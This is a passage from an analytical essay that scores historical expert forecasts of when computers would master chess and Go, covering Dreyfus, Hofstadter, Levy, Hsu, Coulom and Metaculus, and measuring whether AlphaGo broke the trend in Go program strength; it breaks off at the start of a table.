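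The game against Dreyfus proved little about Mac Hack's strength. Dreyfus called himself a "rank amateur," and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. Mac Hack's rating of about 1600 is much better evidence.

Papert's more serious objection was that Dreyfus had not said what would count as a significant development. If Mac Hack's play counted, the paper's method of locating the limits of AI had failed within two years. But if only world-champion play counted, Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded who hoped only for ordinary human competence.

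On May 12, 1997, the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Dreyfus said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that the win was a significant achievement but had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world. He argued that chess is cut off from the rest of life, so a fast enough machine can run through its possibilities. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, accused him of moving the goalposts and said that 30 years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered, "I never said that computers couldn't play chess," and said he had always accepted that they could in principle play at championship level.

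The denial is accurate but incomplete. The 1965 paper does concede that a machine could calculate chess completely, but Dreyfus also wrote that exhaustive enumeration could not deal with chess or Go in practice. He put both games in a class of activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent," and wrote that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion." A reader in 1965 would reasonably have taken this as a forecast that no digital computer would play chess well in the foreseeable future.

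His 1997 explanation was also incomplete, because Go is as cut off from everyday life as chess and a machine could in principle calculate it too. Yet the leading Go program that year still needed an 11-stone handicap against trainee professionals. We can infer from a game's formal rules that perfect play is computable, but not when a program will play well.

### Hofstadter's bored chess champion

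The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that a program might one day beat everybody at chess, but that it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Unlike Dreyfus's argument, this forecast had a clear test, because a champion-level program that only played chess would disprove it.

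Deep Blue was such a program. The computer scientist Ernest Davis considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved" even before the 1997 match, because the machine that had lost to Kasparov in 1996 could beat almost anyone but could not answer "What is checkmate?" Still, Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* called Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out the machine's weaknesses, which Deep Blue could not do.

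A year later Deep Blue won. Davis had allowed for that possibility, saying that a reasoner with this power of abstraction would still be far more adaptable. That may be true of reasoning in general, but Hofstadter's forecast about what it takes to win at chess was wrong.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but now he kept only music and literature in that group. Much later, in an interview posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said the speed of recent progress suggested that "everything that I used to believe"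 was being overturned.

The optimists had also assumed that strong chess needed humanlike thinking. *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022) quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the first AI researchers' faith that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect. Simon expected programs to think like humans soon, so he set his date far too early. He told the Times in 1996 that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. Hofstadter was also wrong about what a program needed, but he expected humanlike thinking to be very hard to achieve, so he ruled out a champion that could only play chess.

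### Strength by another route

The claim that experts see good moves without calculating describes their experience fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence of what their brains do. Papert pointed out that a clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Dennett went further in a 2007 essay, quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), describing Kasparov's brain as "a massively parallel search engine" that was very good at skipping unpromising lines. He qualified this with "so far as we know," and a chess match cannot settle whether the description is correct.

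Deep Blue showed that forecasters did not need to settle the question of intuition. Simon thought that grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 positions before a move, while Deep Blue examined 200 million every second. A program that searches on this scale can match an expert's results even if it has nothing like an expert's intuition.

Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as search. Lake (1997) reports that IBM improved the machine's evaluation of positions and gave it more chess knowledge before the rematch, and *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes the team taking it "to chess school." This also counts against Dreyfus, because programmers managed to write down a rough version of what grandmasters knew, and deep search made up for much of the roughness.

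In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus observed that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, including in chess, those without had done as well or better. He used this as evidence against Simon's approach, but did not ask how well programs without heuristics might play on faster machines. Papert complained that Dreyfus's account of computing allowed "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'."

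Dreyfus also neglected the numbers when he distinguished checkers, which he thought computers could handle, from chess. He wrote that a checkers program could explore every possibility as many as 20 moves deep. Papert suggested averages of seven legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Even in checkers, 20 plies would produce 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, sequences, which would take more than 12 years to search at Deep Blue's speed. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, a 20-ply search would take about three seconds in checkers and about 68 days in chess. That gap is large, but faster machines and better pruning can close it.

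Dreyfus also overestimated how well programs played checkers. He repeated the false report that Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former state champion, when it was still no match for the best players. His belief in the publicity partly explains why he saw a contrast between mastery in checkers and failure in chess, which he took as evidence of a boundary.

### Patterns nobody wrote down

AlphaZero is harder to interpret, because its neural network picks out promising moves and a search then checks them, which is close to zeroing in followed by counting out. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the program it beat. AlphaZero still examined nearly five million positions in a one-minute move, so it relied on calculation far more than any human does.

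A defender of Dreyfus can say that this supports him. Nobody managed to write down a master's judgment in full, and the program that acquired something like it, AlphaZero, did so by learning. In 1965 Dreyfus had called for research on machines capable of "global and indeterminate" processing. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted researchers who relied on logic and problem solving with those who simulated neurons and studied learning. AlphaZero belongs to the second tradition. Dreyfus said on the NewsHour that there was no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent, and that his criticism applied to programs that manipulate symbols by rules.

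A critic can reply that AlphaZero ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said would not be enough. In the 1965 paper he looked forward to "non-digital automata" and left the exception for simulated neurons out of his conclusions. But in *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) accepted that a digital machine can simulate even an analogue computer whose output is a precise mathematical function of its input. A neural network is such a function, so by his own account a digital computer could run one, and he had no general reason to say that such a computer could not learn to judge a chess position.

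The mistake is to confuse two senses of "rules". A program can follow rules at every step without anybody having written rules for the skill it displays. AlphaZero follows exact instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of them specifies when a knight is well placed. Papert made this point in 1968 about a robot that recognized building blocks. Its program consisted of low-level machine instructions, and nothing in it looked like a definition of a block.

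The critic is right about the forecast, but the defender correctly explains why the programs of 1965 played badly. The defender's case still has a limit, because Deep Blue, using an evaluation function designed by people, beat the world champion 20 years before AlphaZero.

### What Dreyfus got right

In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh rate Dreyfus highly for an outsider to the field. They credit him with predicting correctly that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and with recognizing a pattern in which early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. They think his main error was pushing his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

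In December 1965, with less than two years left on Simon's forecast, Dreyfus's argument was a better guide than the forecast to what would happen in chess by the deadline. By 1990 the same argument was a bad guide. Dreyfus's observations about slow progress could have supported a forecast of "not within ten years," but not a limit on all digital computers.

One success is also weak evidence of how reliable such arguments are. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* objected that people study Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right. Outsiders who argued just as confidently and were simply wrong are less likely to be remembered.

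Papert identified the general flaw in 1968, when he pointed out that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm could work. Showing that programmers cannot write down an expert's intuition rules out only one way to achieve strong play. A skeptic must also rule out deeper search, learned evaluation and any method that nobody has yet invented. That would take something like a mathematical proof, and the proof would have to concern the right task. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, for example, doubted that full-scale poker would ever be solved, but this left open whether a program could beat professionals at it.

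The argument from intuition was more persuasive in Go than in chess. David Levy pointed out that Go experts could not explain what made a good shape. Deep search, which had made chess programs strong, also did not work well in Go.

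## Experts' guesses about Go before AlphaGo

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the journalist George Johnson wrote an article about why humans would remain the champions at Go for a long time. He quoted Piet Hut, a Princeton astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans, "maybe even longer." Hut pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Johnson asked Hut for a reaction. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied in Johnson's article, which the Deccan Herald carried.

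Hut was probably right about how weak the programs of 1997 were. Handtalk, the best of them, played at about 6 kyu, roughly 15 stones below the top professionals if a new professional is about as strong as a 7-dan amateur. But to take a hundred years to close that gap, programs would have had to gain only one stone every six or seven years, and they had been improving much faster than that. The wait turned out to be 19 years, so Hut's prediction was 5.3 times too long. Herbert Simon's chess forecast was proportionally closer, off by a factor of four.

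David Levy also expected Go to take decades, though fewer than Hut did. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. This was a safe forecast, because Handtalk still needed an 11-stone handicap against trainees in 1997. From then on, he told "anyone who would listen" that world champion level would take until about 2035, as he recalled in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* a month before the Lee match.

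Levy gave two reasons. One was the number of possible moves, and the other was that strong players often could not explain why a move was best, or why one position was better than another and by how much. They would say that one side's stones had better "shape," which other experts understood but programmers could not turn into numbers. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from the experts.

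Levy was right that experts could not state their reasons, but a large record of their moves was enough for AlphaGo's designers. In Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes how they trained a neural network on 30 million positions from 160,000 games to predict the move the human player had chosen in each position. The network then improved by playing against itself.

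He also had good reason to revise the date sooner. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, by three of the university's researchers, explains that Fuego contained no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules. It chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The game showed that a program could beat a professional without any expert's account of good shape, though not that the method would work on a full board.

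Levy kept repeating the same date as the milestone came closer, so his forecast got worse relative to the true wait. In 1994 he predicted a wait of 41 years when the true wait was 22, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio was 4.2 by 2010 and 10.5 by 2014. Levy blamed the mistake on not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, would take up computer Go, and added that at least he hadn't bet on the forecast this time.

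### Hsu's plan for a Go machine

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, was much more optimistic than Levy. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2007), he wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years using Deep Blue's brute-force method. He explained his reasoning, unlike most people who have guessed at a date for Go. Hsu was by then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, organizing a student project to test the idea.

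Deep Blue typically searched 12 plies ahead in every line, and Hsu wanted a Go machine to do the same with about 200 legal moves at each turn. Each extra ply would multiply the search by 200, but alpha-beta search cuts that multiplier to its square root, about 14. Hsu added a newer technique called null-move pruning, in which the program searches a position as if a player had passed instead of moving. If that player still stands well after a shallower search, the program treats the position as good and skips the rest of the line. Together the two methods reduce the multiplier to roughly the fourth root of 200, just under four. That is lower than the multiplier of about six that alpha-beta search alone gives in chess, so a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go.

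However, the machine could not evaluate the positions it reached. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones will survive requires searching between 1,000 and a million positions. A board can easily have more than ten such groups, and each can affect its neighbors, so working through every combination would take longer than the age of the universe. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a nearby move changed the situation. He thought this might limit the evaluation of a position to a million steps.

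The machine therefore had to be up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Hsu got there with three gains of a hundredfold each:

- A single chip made with 2007 technology could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
- Running 480 of these chips together would add at least another factor of 100.
- Ten more years of improvement in chips would add a third.

His "gut feeling" was that a machine a hundred times slower than this, searching a trillion positions a second, would be enough.

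The ten years in Hsu's forecast ended in October 2017. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 19 months before that and the top-ranked Ke Jie five months before it, so the forecast came true under either reading of "world champion level." But Hsu had expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part in a machine that could beat the best humans, and AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search. A blog post, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had objected to his article on this point. Its author thought that Monte Carlo search was "obviously" the most promising direction and that the article should have been called "Back to the Future."

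Apparently no one built Hsu's machine, so we don't know whether his method would have worked. Its weakest step is probably storing the results of local fights, because he offered no test of how often one fight would affect another.

### The show of hands in 2012

Ken Thompson told his story about the 1980 chess poll at the Turing centenary in San Francisco, held on June 15 and 16, 2012. The computing society ACM, which organized the event, reported an audience of more than 1,000 (ACM, 2012). According to Communications of the ACM, 32 of the 39 living winners of the Turing Award, the society's highest prize, attended.

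During a panel discussion, somebody asked Thompson when computers would beat people at Go. He first told the story of the poll as a warning against optimism, then said he was very pessimistic about Go. The moderator asked the audience the same question, starting at 90 years and counting down by tens. Some hands went up at 90 years, more at 50, and a fair number at 10.

When the moderator asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man raised his hand, and people laughed. When asked why, he cited recent progress in areas such as analyzing facial expressions and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

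A blogger who came across the recording argued that these eminent computer scientists had done worse than chance. There were ten options, so if everyone had guessed at random, about a tenth of the audience would have been right.

People who watched the recording raised two objections to this. The first was that the moderator's question was unclear, since "ninety years" could have meant "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now." The audience seems to have split between the two. Anyone who took it to mean "within" and expected a program to win in 50 years should already have had a hand up at 90, so the new hands at 50 must have come from people who took it to mean "about." Some of those who raised a hand at ten years may have meant "within ten years," which was correct, and then lowered it at "less than ten" because they thought the moderator now meant something much sooner.

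The second objection was that many people never raised a hand. They may have thought computers would take more than a century to master Go, or they may have had no opinion, since most of the audience had no special knowledge of Go programs.

These objections make it impossible to calculate the audience's median date or compare it with chance. The audience still deserves some criticism, because programs of strong amateur standard already existed in 2012, yet a room full of computer scientists found it funny that someone expected a win within the decade. Thompson, an authority on computer games, may have contributed to that reaction by opening with a warning that optimists had embarrassed themselves the last time.

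### Coulom, Schaeffer and Bowling

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go in 2006, and his program Crazy Stone was one of the strongest in the world. In 2014 Alan Levinovitz, writing a feature for Wired, asked him when a program would win without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

Coulom gave no calculation, but the results of the time explain his caution. According to CNRS News, French programs, including his Crazy Stone, beat professionals between 2007 and 2013 only on small boards or with handicaps. Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on a full board, but with a four-stone handicap. Progress had also slowed since the first years of Monte Carlo search.

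Coulom's date of about 2024 was roughly eight years too late, and his ratio was about 5, nearly as large as Hut's. His was a hedged answer to a journalist, which should count less against a forecaster than a considered estimate, but people went on to quote it.

The University of Alberta researchers behind Fuego had the same evidence but were more hopeful. In their July 2014 article for IEEE Spectrum, Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto acknowledged the slowdown but expected Go programs "eventually" to match the best humans. Schaeffer found it plausible that this would happen soon. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. The arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in between had changed his mind, but not Levy's. "Soon" cannot be scored like a date, but it was a better guide than the predicted dates of 2024 and 2035.

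The most confident of these forecasts came from Michael Bowling, also at Alberta, whose group had developed the program that essentially solved heads-up limit hold 'em. At a conference in early 2015, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, asked him how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Even if the milestone is AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, it came more than two and a half years before the five years were up.

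Brundage reported this conversation only in early 2016, after DeepMind had announced the win over Fan Hui. People are more likely to remember and repeat a forecast that has just come true, so the forecast from this conversation is weaker evidence than Coulom's printed one.

### The Metaculus question

*In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), a question about Go, opened on December 22, 2015, on Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities for future events and can change them as news arrives. It set a time limit and named a class of opponent, unlike the question "when will computers beat humans?" It drew forecasts from 131 people and closed on March 1, 2016, with the community forecast at 90 percent. It resolved as Yes on March 15, the day AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol.

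The forecasters had been much less sure at the start. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), Scott Alexander gives the probability as 30 percent before the Fan Hui match and 90 percent afterward, though "before and after the announcement" would be more accurate. The match took place in October 2015, two months before the question opened, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 27, 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*. For about five weeks, forecasters did not know that a program had already shown it could do what they were forecasting.

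The probability stayed below 100 percent because, as Alexander recalls, people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. The match had also taken place in 2015, and the question asked about 2016. Most forecasters reasoned that a program that had beaten one professional 5–0 would soon beat another.

A forecast of 30 percent has a Brier score of 0.49 here, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01, but by then the hard part of the question had been answered. Alexander thinks the site's forecasters were at most slightly better than other people at anticipating AlphaGo.

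The Metaculus forecasters, who made their predictions before the AlphaGo news, did not as a group think Go was ten years off. They gave a computer win a 30 percent chance within a year. If the yearly chance is constant, an even chance of a win within ten years implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7 percent, in any one year, which is less than a quarter of their figure. At 30 percent a year, the chance of a win reaches even in about two years. However, their question required a win over only a professional, not a champion.

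### Was Go thought to be a decade away?

Marking the tenth anniversary of the Lee match in March, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible." This has become the standard account of AlphaGo. DeepMind gave a version of it from the beginning, in its January 2016 Nature paper, which described a win over a professional as something people had thought was at least a decade away.

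Others repeated the figure within weeks, usually without naming anyone who had predicted it. A photo caption in the Associated Press article *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) attributed it to "experts." Koch gave "at least a decade" in Scientific American that March without citing a source.

Some people who knew the field said that AlphaGo's success came sooner than expected. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said many experts had not expected a program to crack Go in the next decade, and Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon." Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, told Nature in an interview that appears in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had expected computers to reach professional level, but "the feeling was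 it was going to take another 10 years or ..." His account is useful because it describes Go players, who had no interest in making DeepMind's achievement look larger. But all three were speaking after the result, about what other people had thought.

The ten-year figure was circulating before AlphaGo, and much of that probably goes back to Coulom. Big Think summarized the 2014 Wired feature with the statement that "experts predict" computers would not dominate Go for at least ten years. If this refers to Coulom's remark, Big Think attributed one programmer's guess to several experts and changed his "maybe" to "at least."

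Brundage objected to the claim in early 2016, before the Lee match. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts believed about Go, and argued that the statements in the press rested on selected quotations. Opinion had been divided. Besides Bowling, Brundage cited himself and others who had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He also cited Alex Champandard, who remembered that experts at a gathering on game AI about a year earlier had generally agreed that progress would speed up if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort.

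Coulom's forecast of ten years may have assumed that most Go programs would still be the work of one or two people, as they were in 2014. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and gave them far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. The forecast might have been reasonable for the old level of effort, but nobody asked Coulom what he was assuming.

The wording has also changed. In 2016 the ten-year estimate usually referred to beating a professional, but in 2026 Hassabis applied it to beating a world champion, which is harder. His sentence is literally true only if experts thought 2026 was the earliest possible date. Hut and Levy gave later dates, but Coulom's answer pointed to 2024, and an estimate of "maybe ten years" doesn't rule out two. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that many people expected Go to take about another ten years and some well-informed people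 expected it within five. Nobody counted how many people held each view.

### Errors of date and errors of method

The table measures each forecast against AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Error in date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late | Beginners could soon beat any program |
| David Levy | From 1994 | About 2035 | 19 years late | Experts could not explain their moves |
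| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | None | Faster chess-style search |
| Man in the Turing centenary audience | 2012 | Before 2022 | None | Progress on problems such as reading faces |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | Eight years late | None recorded |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | None | None recorded |

The three correct forecasts all gave deadlines, which are easier to get right than specific dates. A forecast of "within ten years" is correct whether the event happens next month or in the ninth year.

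Experts could predict the date well without foreseeing the method. Hsu got the date right but backed a technique that AlphaGo's designers did not use. Coulom was off by eight years, even though he had introduced the kind of search that AlphaGo used. Hsu's success was not pure luck, because he counted on computers becoming much faster, and faster computers also helped make large neural networks practical. A forecast based on hardware can be right despite a mistake about software if the winning method needs the same hardware.

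The Alberta researchers were right about Monte Carlo search but underestimated how much knowledge of Go it needed. They thought programs would reach the top with "a dash of knowledge," such as small patterns of stones to guide the random moves, and they looked forward to "the triumph of ignorance." AlphaGo instead learned a great deal about Go. Even with the random continuations switched off, it was stronger than every earlier program because its network could estimate who was ahead.

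Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for good results such as wins. In a chapter on the future of the field, a 2012 book on reinforcement learning stated that such methods "can hardly be employed well" for games like Go. It gave two reasons: a function that estimates the value of a Go position is very hard to learn accurately, and a more elaborate function takes longer to compute, which leaves less time for search.

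The passage mainly described the methods of 2012 and set no date. It added that new reinforcement learning methods that could learn an accurate value function and still evaluate positions quickly would be very interesting to find. DeepMind's value network did this within four years.

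## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in Go strength

Few of the people who guessed a date for Go said how fast programs were improving, although measurements existed. The most useful came from KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other and earn ranks from their results. A blog post, *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), lists the ranks that Zen, one of the strongest programs, held there:

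| Year | Zen's rank on KGS |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan |
| 2010 | 3 dan |
| 2011 | 4 dan |
| 2012 | 5 dan |

This is slightly more than one rank a year. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) also found that Zen was gaining close to one dan a year. Older evidence points to a similar rate. Until 2000, the Ing Challenge offered prizes to programs that could beat young trainee professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps, and the handicap programs needed fell by a little under one stone a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarizes Grace's findings as a gain of about one stone a year for three decades, around half of it from faster hardware.

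### Faults in the data

A KGS rank depends on the computer and the time limit as well as the program. Zen had several accounts, and in March 2012 its account for fast games reached 6 dan while one for slower games was at 5 dan. Programmers could use any hardware they liked, and tended to bring better machines to important tournaments.

Readers of the blog post disagreed about how strong Zen was at 5 dan. One estimated that it would be about 3 dan in European tournaments, partly because people, unlike programs, blunder when they play quickly. The blogger pointed out that Zen held the same rank in slower games, but later accepted the estimate after learning that KGS ranks are weaker than European ones.

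The handicap in the Ing Challenge fell unevenly, dropping from 17 stones to 13 in one year but not changing during one three-year stretch. Estimates of programs' strength in the 1980s are little more than informed guesses, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

Handicap games against professionals can also mislead, because people can learn to exploit a program. In 1995 three trainees of about amateur 6 dan each gave Handtalk 13 stones, and two of them lost. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker 5-kyu player, gave it 20 stones and won. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but according to computer-go.info it mattered more that he had studied the program's faults over many games.

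Rating lists for programs have gaps too. CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other, was offline from 2012 to 2015, just before AlphaGo.

### Extrapolating from 2012

If 9-dan professionals are about as strong as a 9-dan amateur would be, which is the assumption used on computer-go.info, a 5-dan program in 2012 had four stones to gain. Even with a little added for the very best players, the gap was under five stones. At one stone a year, a program would reach the top in about 2017. With the European estimate of 3 dan, the gap to 9-dan professionals was six stones, and a program would close it in 2018.

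The handicap games point to an earlier date. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, which the site counts as 3½ stones. That put Zen at about 5½ dan, so gaining a stone a year would have brought it level with a 9-dan professional in the autumn of 2015. But one game is weak evidence. That June, Zen beat another 9-dan professional at four stones but lost to a 6-dan professional at the same handicap.

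Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made one of these calculations before the outcome was known. According to Brundage, Yamashita extended the trend as it stood in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so the forecast was a year too early, with a ratio of 0.8. It was much more accurate than the guesses of 2024 and 2035, but as with Michael Bowling's forecast, Brundage reported it only after the news of the Fan Hui match.

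The same trend misled people about a nearer milestone. When Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, asked members of a Go forum how long it would take a program to hold 7 dan consistently. The 27 voters answered as follows:

| Time until a steady 7 dan | Votes |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 1 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 10 |
| 1 to 2 years | 11 |
| 2 to 3 years | 2 |
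| 3 to 5 years | 0 |
| More than 5 years | 2 |
| "I'll quit Go first" | 1 |

One member wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. Another calculated that, if progress stayed steady, a program would hold 7 dan in slow games by September 2012.

Zen first reached 7 dan on January 28, 2016, after almost four years, which fell within the only range that nobody had chosen. It was doubtful whether the rank was "consistent," since most of Zen's games had been against weaker players with handicaps, and Brundage described the rank as brief. Over the next few days Zen beat two 7-dan and two 8-dan players, though one of the four, a European professional, played without the points that normally compensate White for moving second.

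The doubter had also won an older bet among enthusiasts. In 1997 Darren Cook collected predictions about computer Go, and John Tromp, an amateur player and researcher, thought them too optimistic. Tromp bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. He lost a rerun 3–1 to Zen in January 2012, only about a year after the deadline he had chosen 14 years earlier.

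The forum members' forecasts were too early because progress had slowed. In 2015 professionals were still giving the best programs about four stones, as they had in 2012. That September, three professionals each played Zen at four stones, and two won.

Brundage doubted that a trend line would ever have put superhuman Go ten or more years away, but one based only on progress since March 2012 could have. Zen was already at 6 dan then. If a forecaster in 2015 had assumed one stone of progress in the 3.6 years since, the three stones from 6 dan to 9 dan would have taken about 11 years at that rate. Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" fits this slow period quite well. The longer trend would have given a much earlier date, and a forecaster couldn't have told from the ranks alone which rate would continue.

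### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrives. Suppose the last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress has averaged two units a year. A new result of 800 is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general,

D = (new level − old level) / yearly rate − years elapsed

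AI Impacts classifies a jump as moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and as large if it exceeds 100 years. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

The investigation covers 21 areas of technology, including chess, but not Go. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of suggested research in which AI Impacts called recent Go AI "particularly important" to check, using Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. AI Impacts does not appear to have completed that study, but DeepMind's Nature paper contains the ratings needed for a rough calculation.

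*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament between AlphaGo and the leading Go programs, played at five seconds a move. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games. It was rated 2890, compared with 1929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest rival. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines and was rated 3140.

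One KGS rank corresponds to about 230 points. AlphaGo running on a single machine was therefore 4.2 ranks above Crazy Stone, and the version that played Fan Hui was 5.3 ranks above it.

Winning almost every game shows that the gap was large but not exactly how large, so the handicap games are a useful check. Crazy Stone lost 77 percent of its games to single-machine AlphaGo even with a four-stone handicap, which was worth only three free moves under the tournament's rules. A 77 percent score corresponds to 210 rating points, or nearly one rank. Added to the three ranks from the free moves, that makes a gap of about four ranks, which agrees well with the ratings.

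How early AlphaGo was depends on the trend it is compared with. Crazy Stone's best KGS rank was 6 dan, which Zen had reached in March 2012.

| Earlier trend | AlphaGo on one machine | AlphaGo against Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|
| One rank a year, starting from 6 dan in March 2012 | 0.6 years early | 1.7 years early |
| One rank every 3.6 years, starting from 6 dan in October 2015 | 15 years early | 19 years early |

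Under the long-run trend, AlphaGo's gain of 5.3 ranks equaled 5.3 years of progress. It came 3.6 years after Zen reached 6 dan, so AlphaGo was 1.7 years ahead of the trend. Under the slower trend, each rank equaled 3.6 years of progress, and there was no elapsed time to subtract because the old and new programs played in the same tournament. AlphaGo was therefore either roughly on schedule or a moderate discontinuity, depending on the trend used.

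The long-run trend is the better guide to how surprising AlphaGo's timing should have been, because it covers decades and the slow period after 2012 lasted less than four years. But programs fell below that trend during the slow period, and AlphaGo then rose slightly above it in one step. Someone who followed Go programs closely in 2015 therefore had good reason to be startled, even though the result was not far from what the 2012 trend implied.

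Both rows probably understate the jump in strength that ended with the win over Lee. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional such as Lee is more than two stones stronger than Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated about one rank above him, so DeepMind must have improved it considerably in the five months before the Lee match.

*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the top ratings on the Go server CGOS and describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a "big jump" in 2016, when programs adopted deep learning. The jump is hard to interpret because the server was offline for most of the time between 2012 and 2016, and several years of gradual improvement during that gap would also look like a jump.

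### Hardware, people and data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has used AlphaGo to argue that a small technical advance can produce a sudden leap in ability. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he wrote that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance." Its designers used familiar kinds of neural networks and search, but its rating was far above its rivals'.

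Brundage had argued in early 2016 that the comparison with earlier programs was unfair, for four reasons:

- **Hardware.** The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. No earlier Go program was known to have used nearly as much.
- **People.** DeepMind's team of 15 to 20 was far larger than the one or two people behind most Go programs.
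- **Data.** AlphaGo had learned from human games on KGS, and nobody knew how much it depended on them.
- **Rivals.** Other programs were already improving through neural networks. Darkforest, the work of one or two people at Facebook, had gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different numbers of processors and with parts of it switched off, which lets us check the argument about hardware. AlphaGo uses a policy network to suggest moves, a value network to estimate who will win, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end.

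| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
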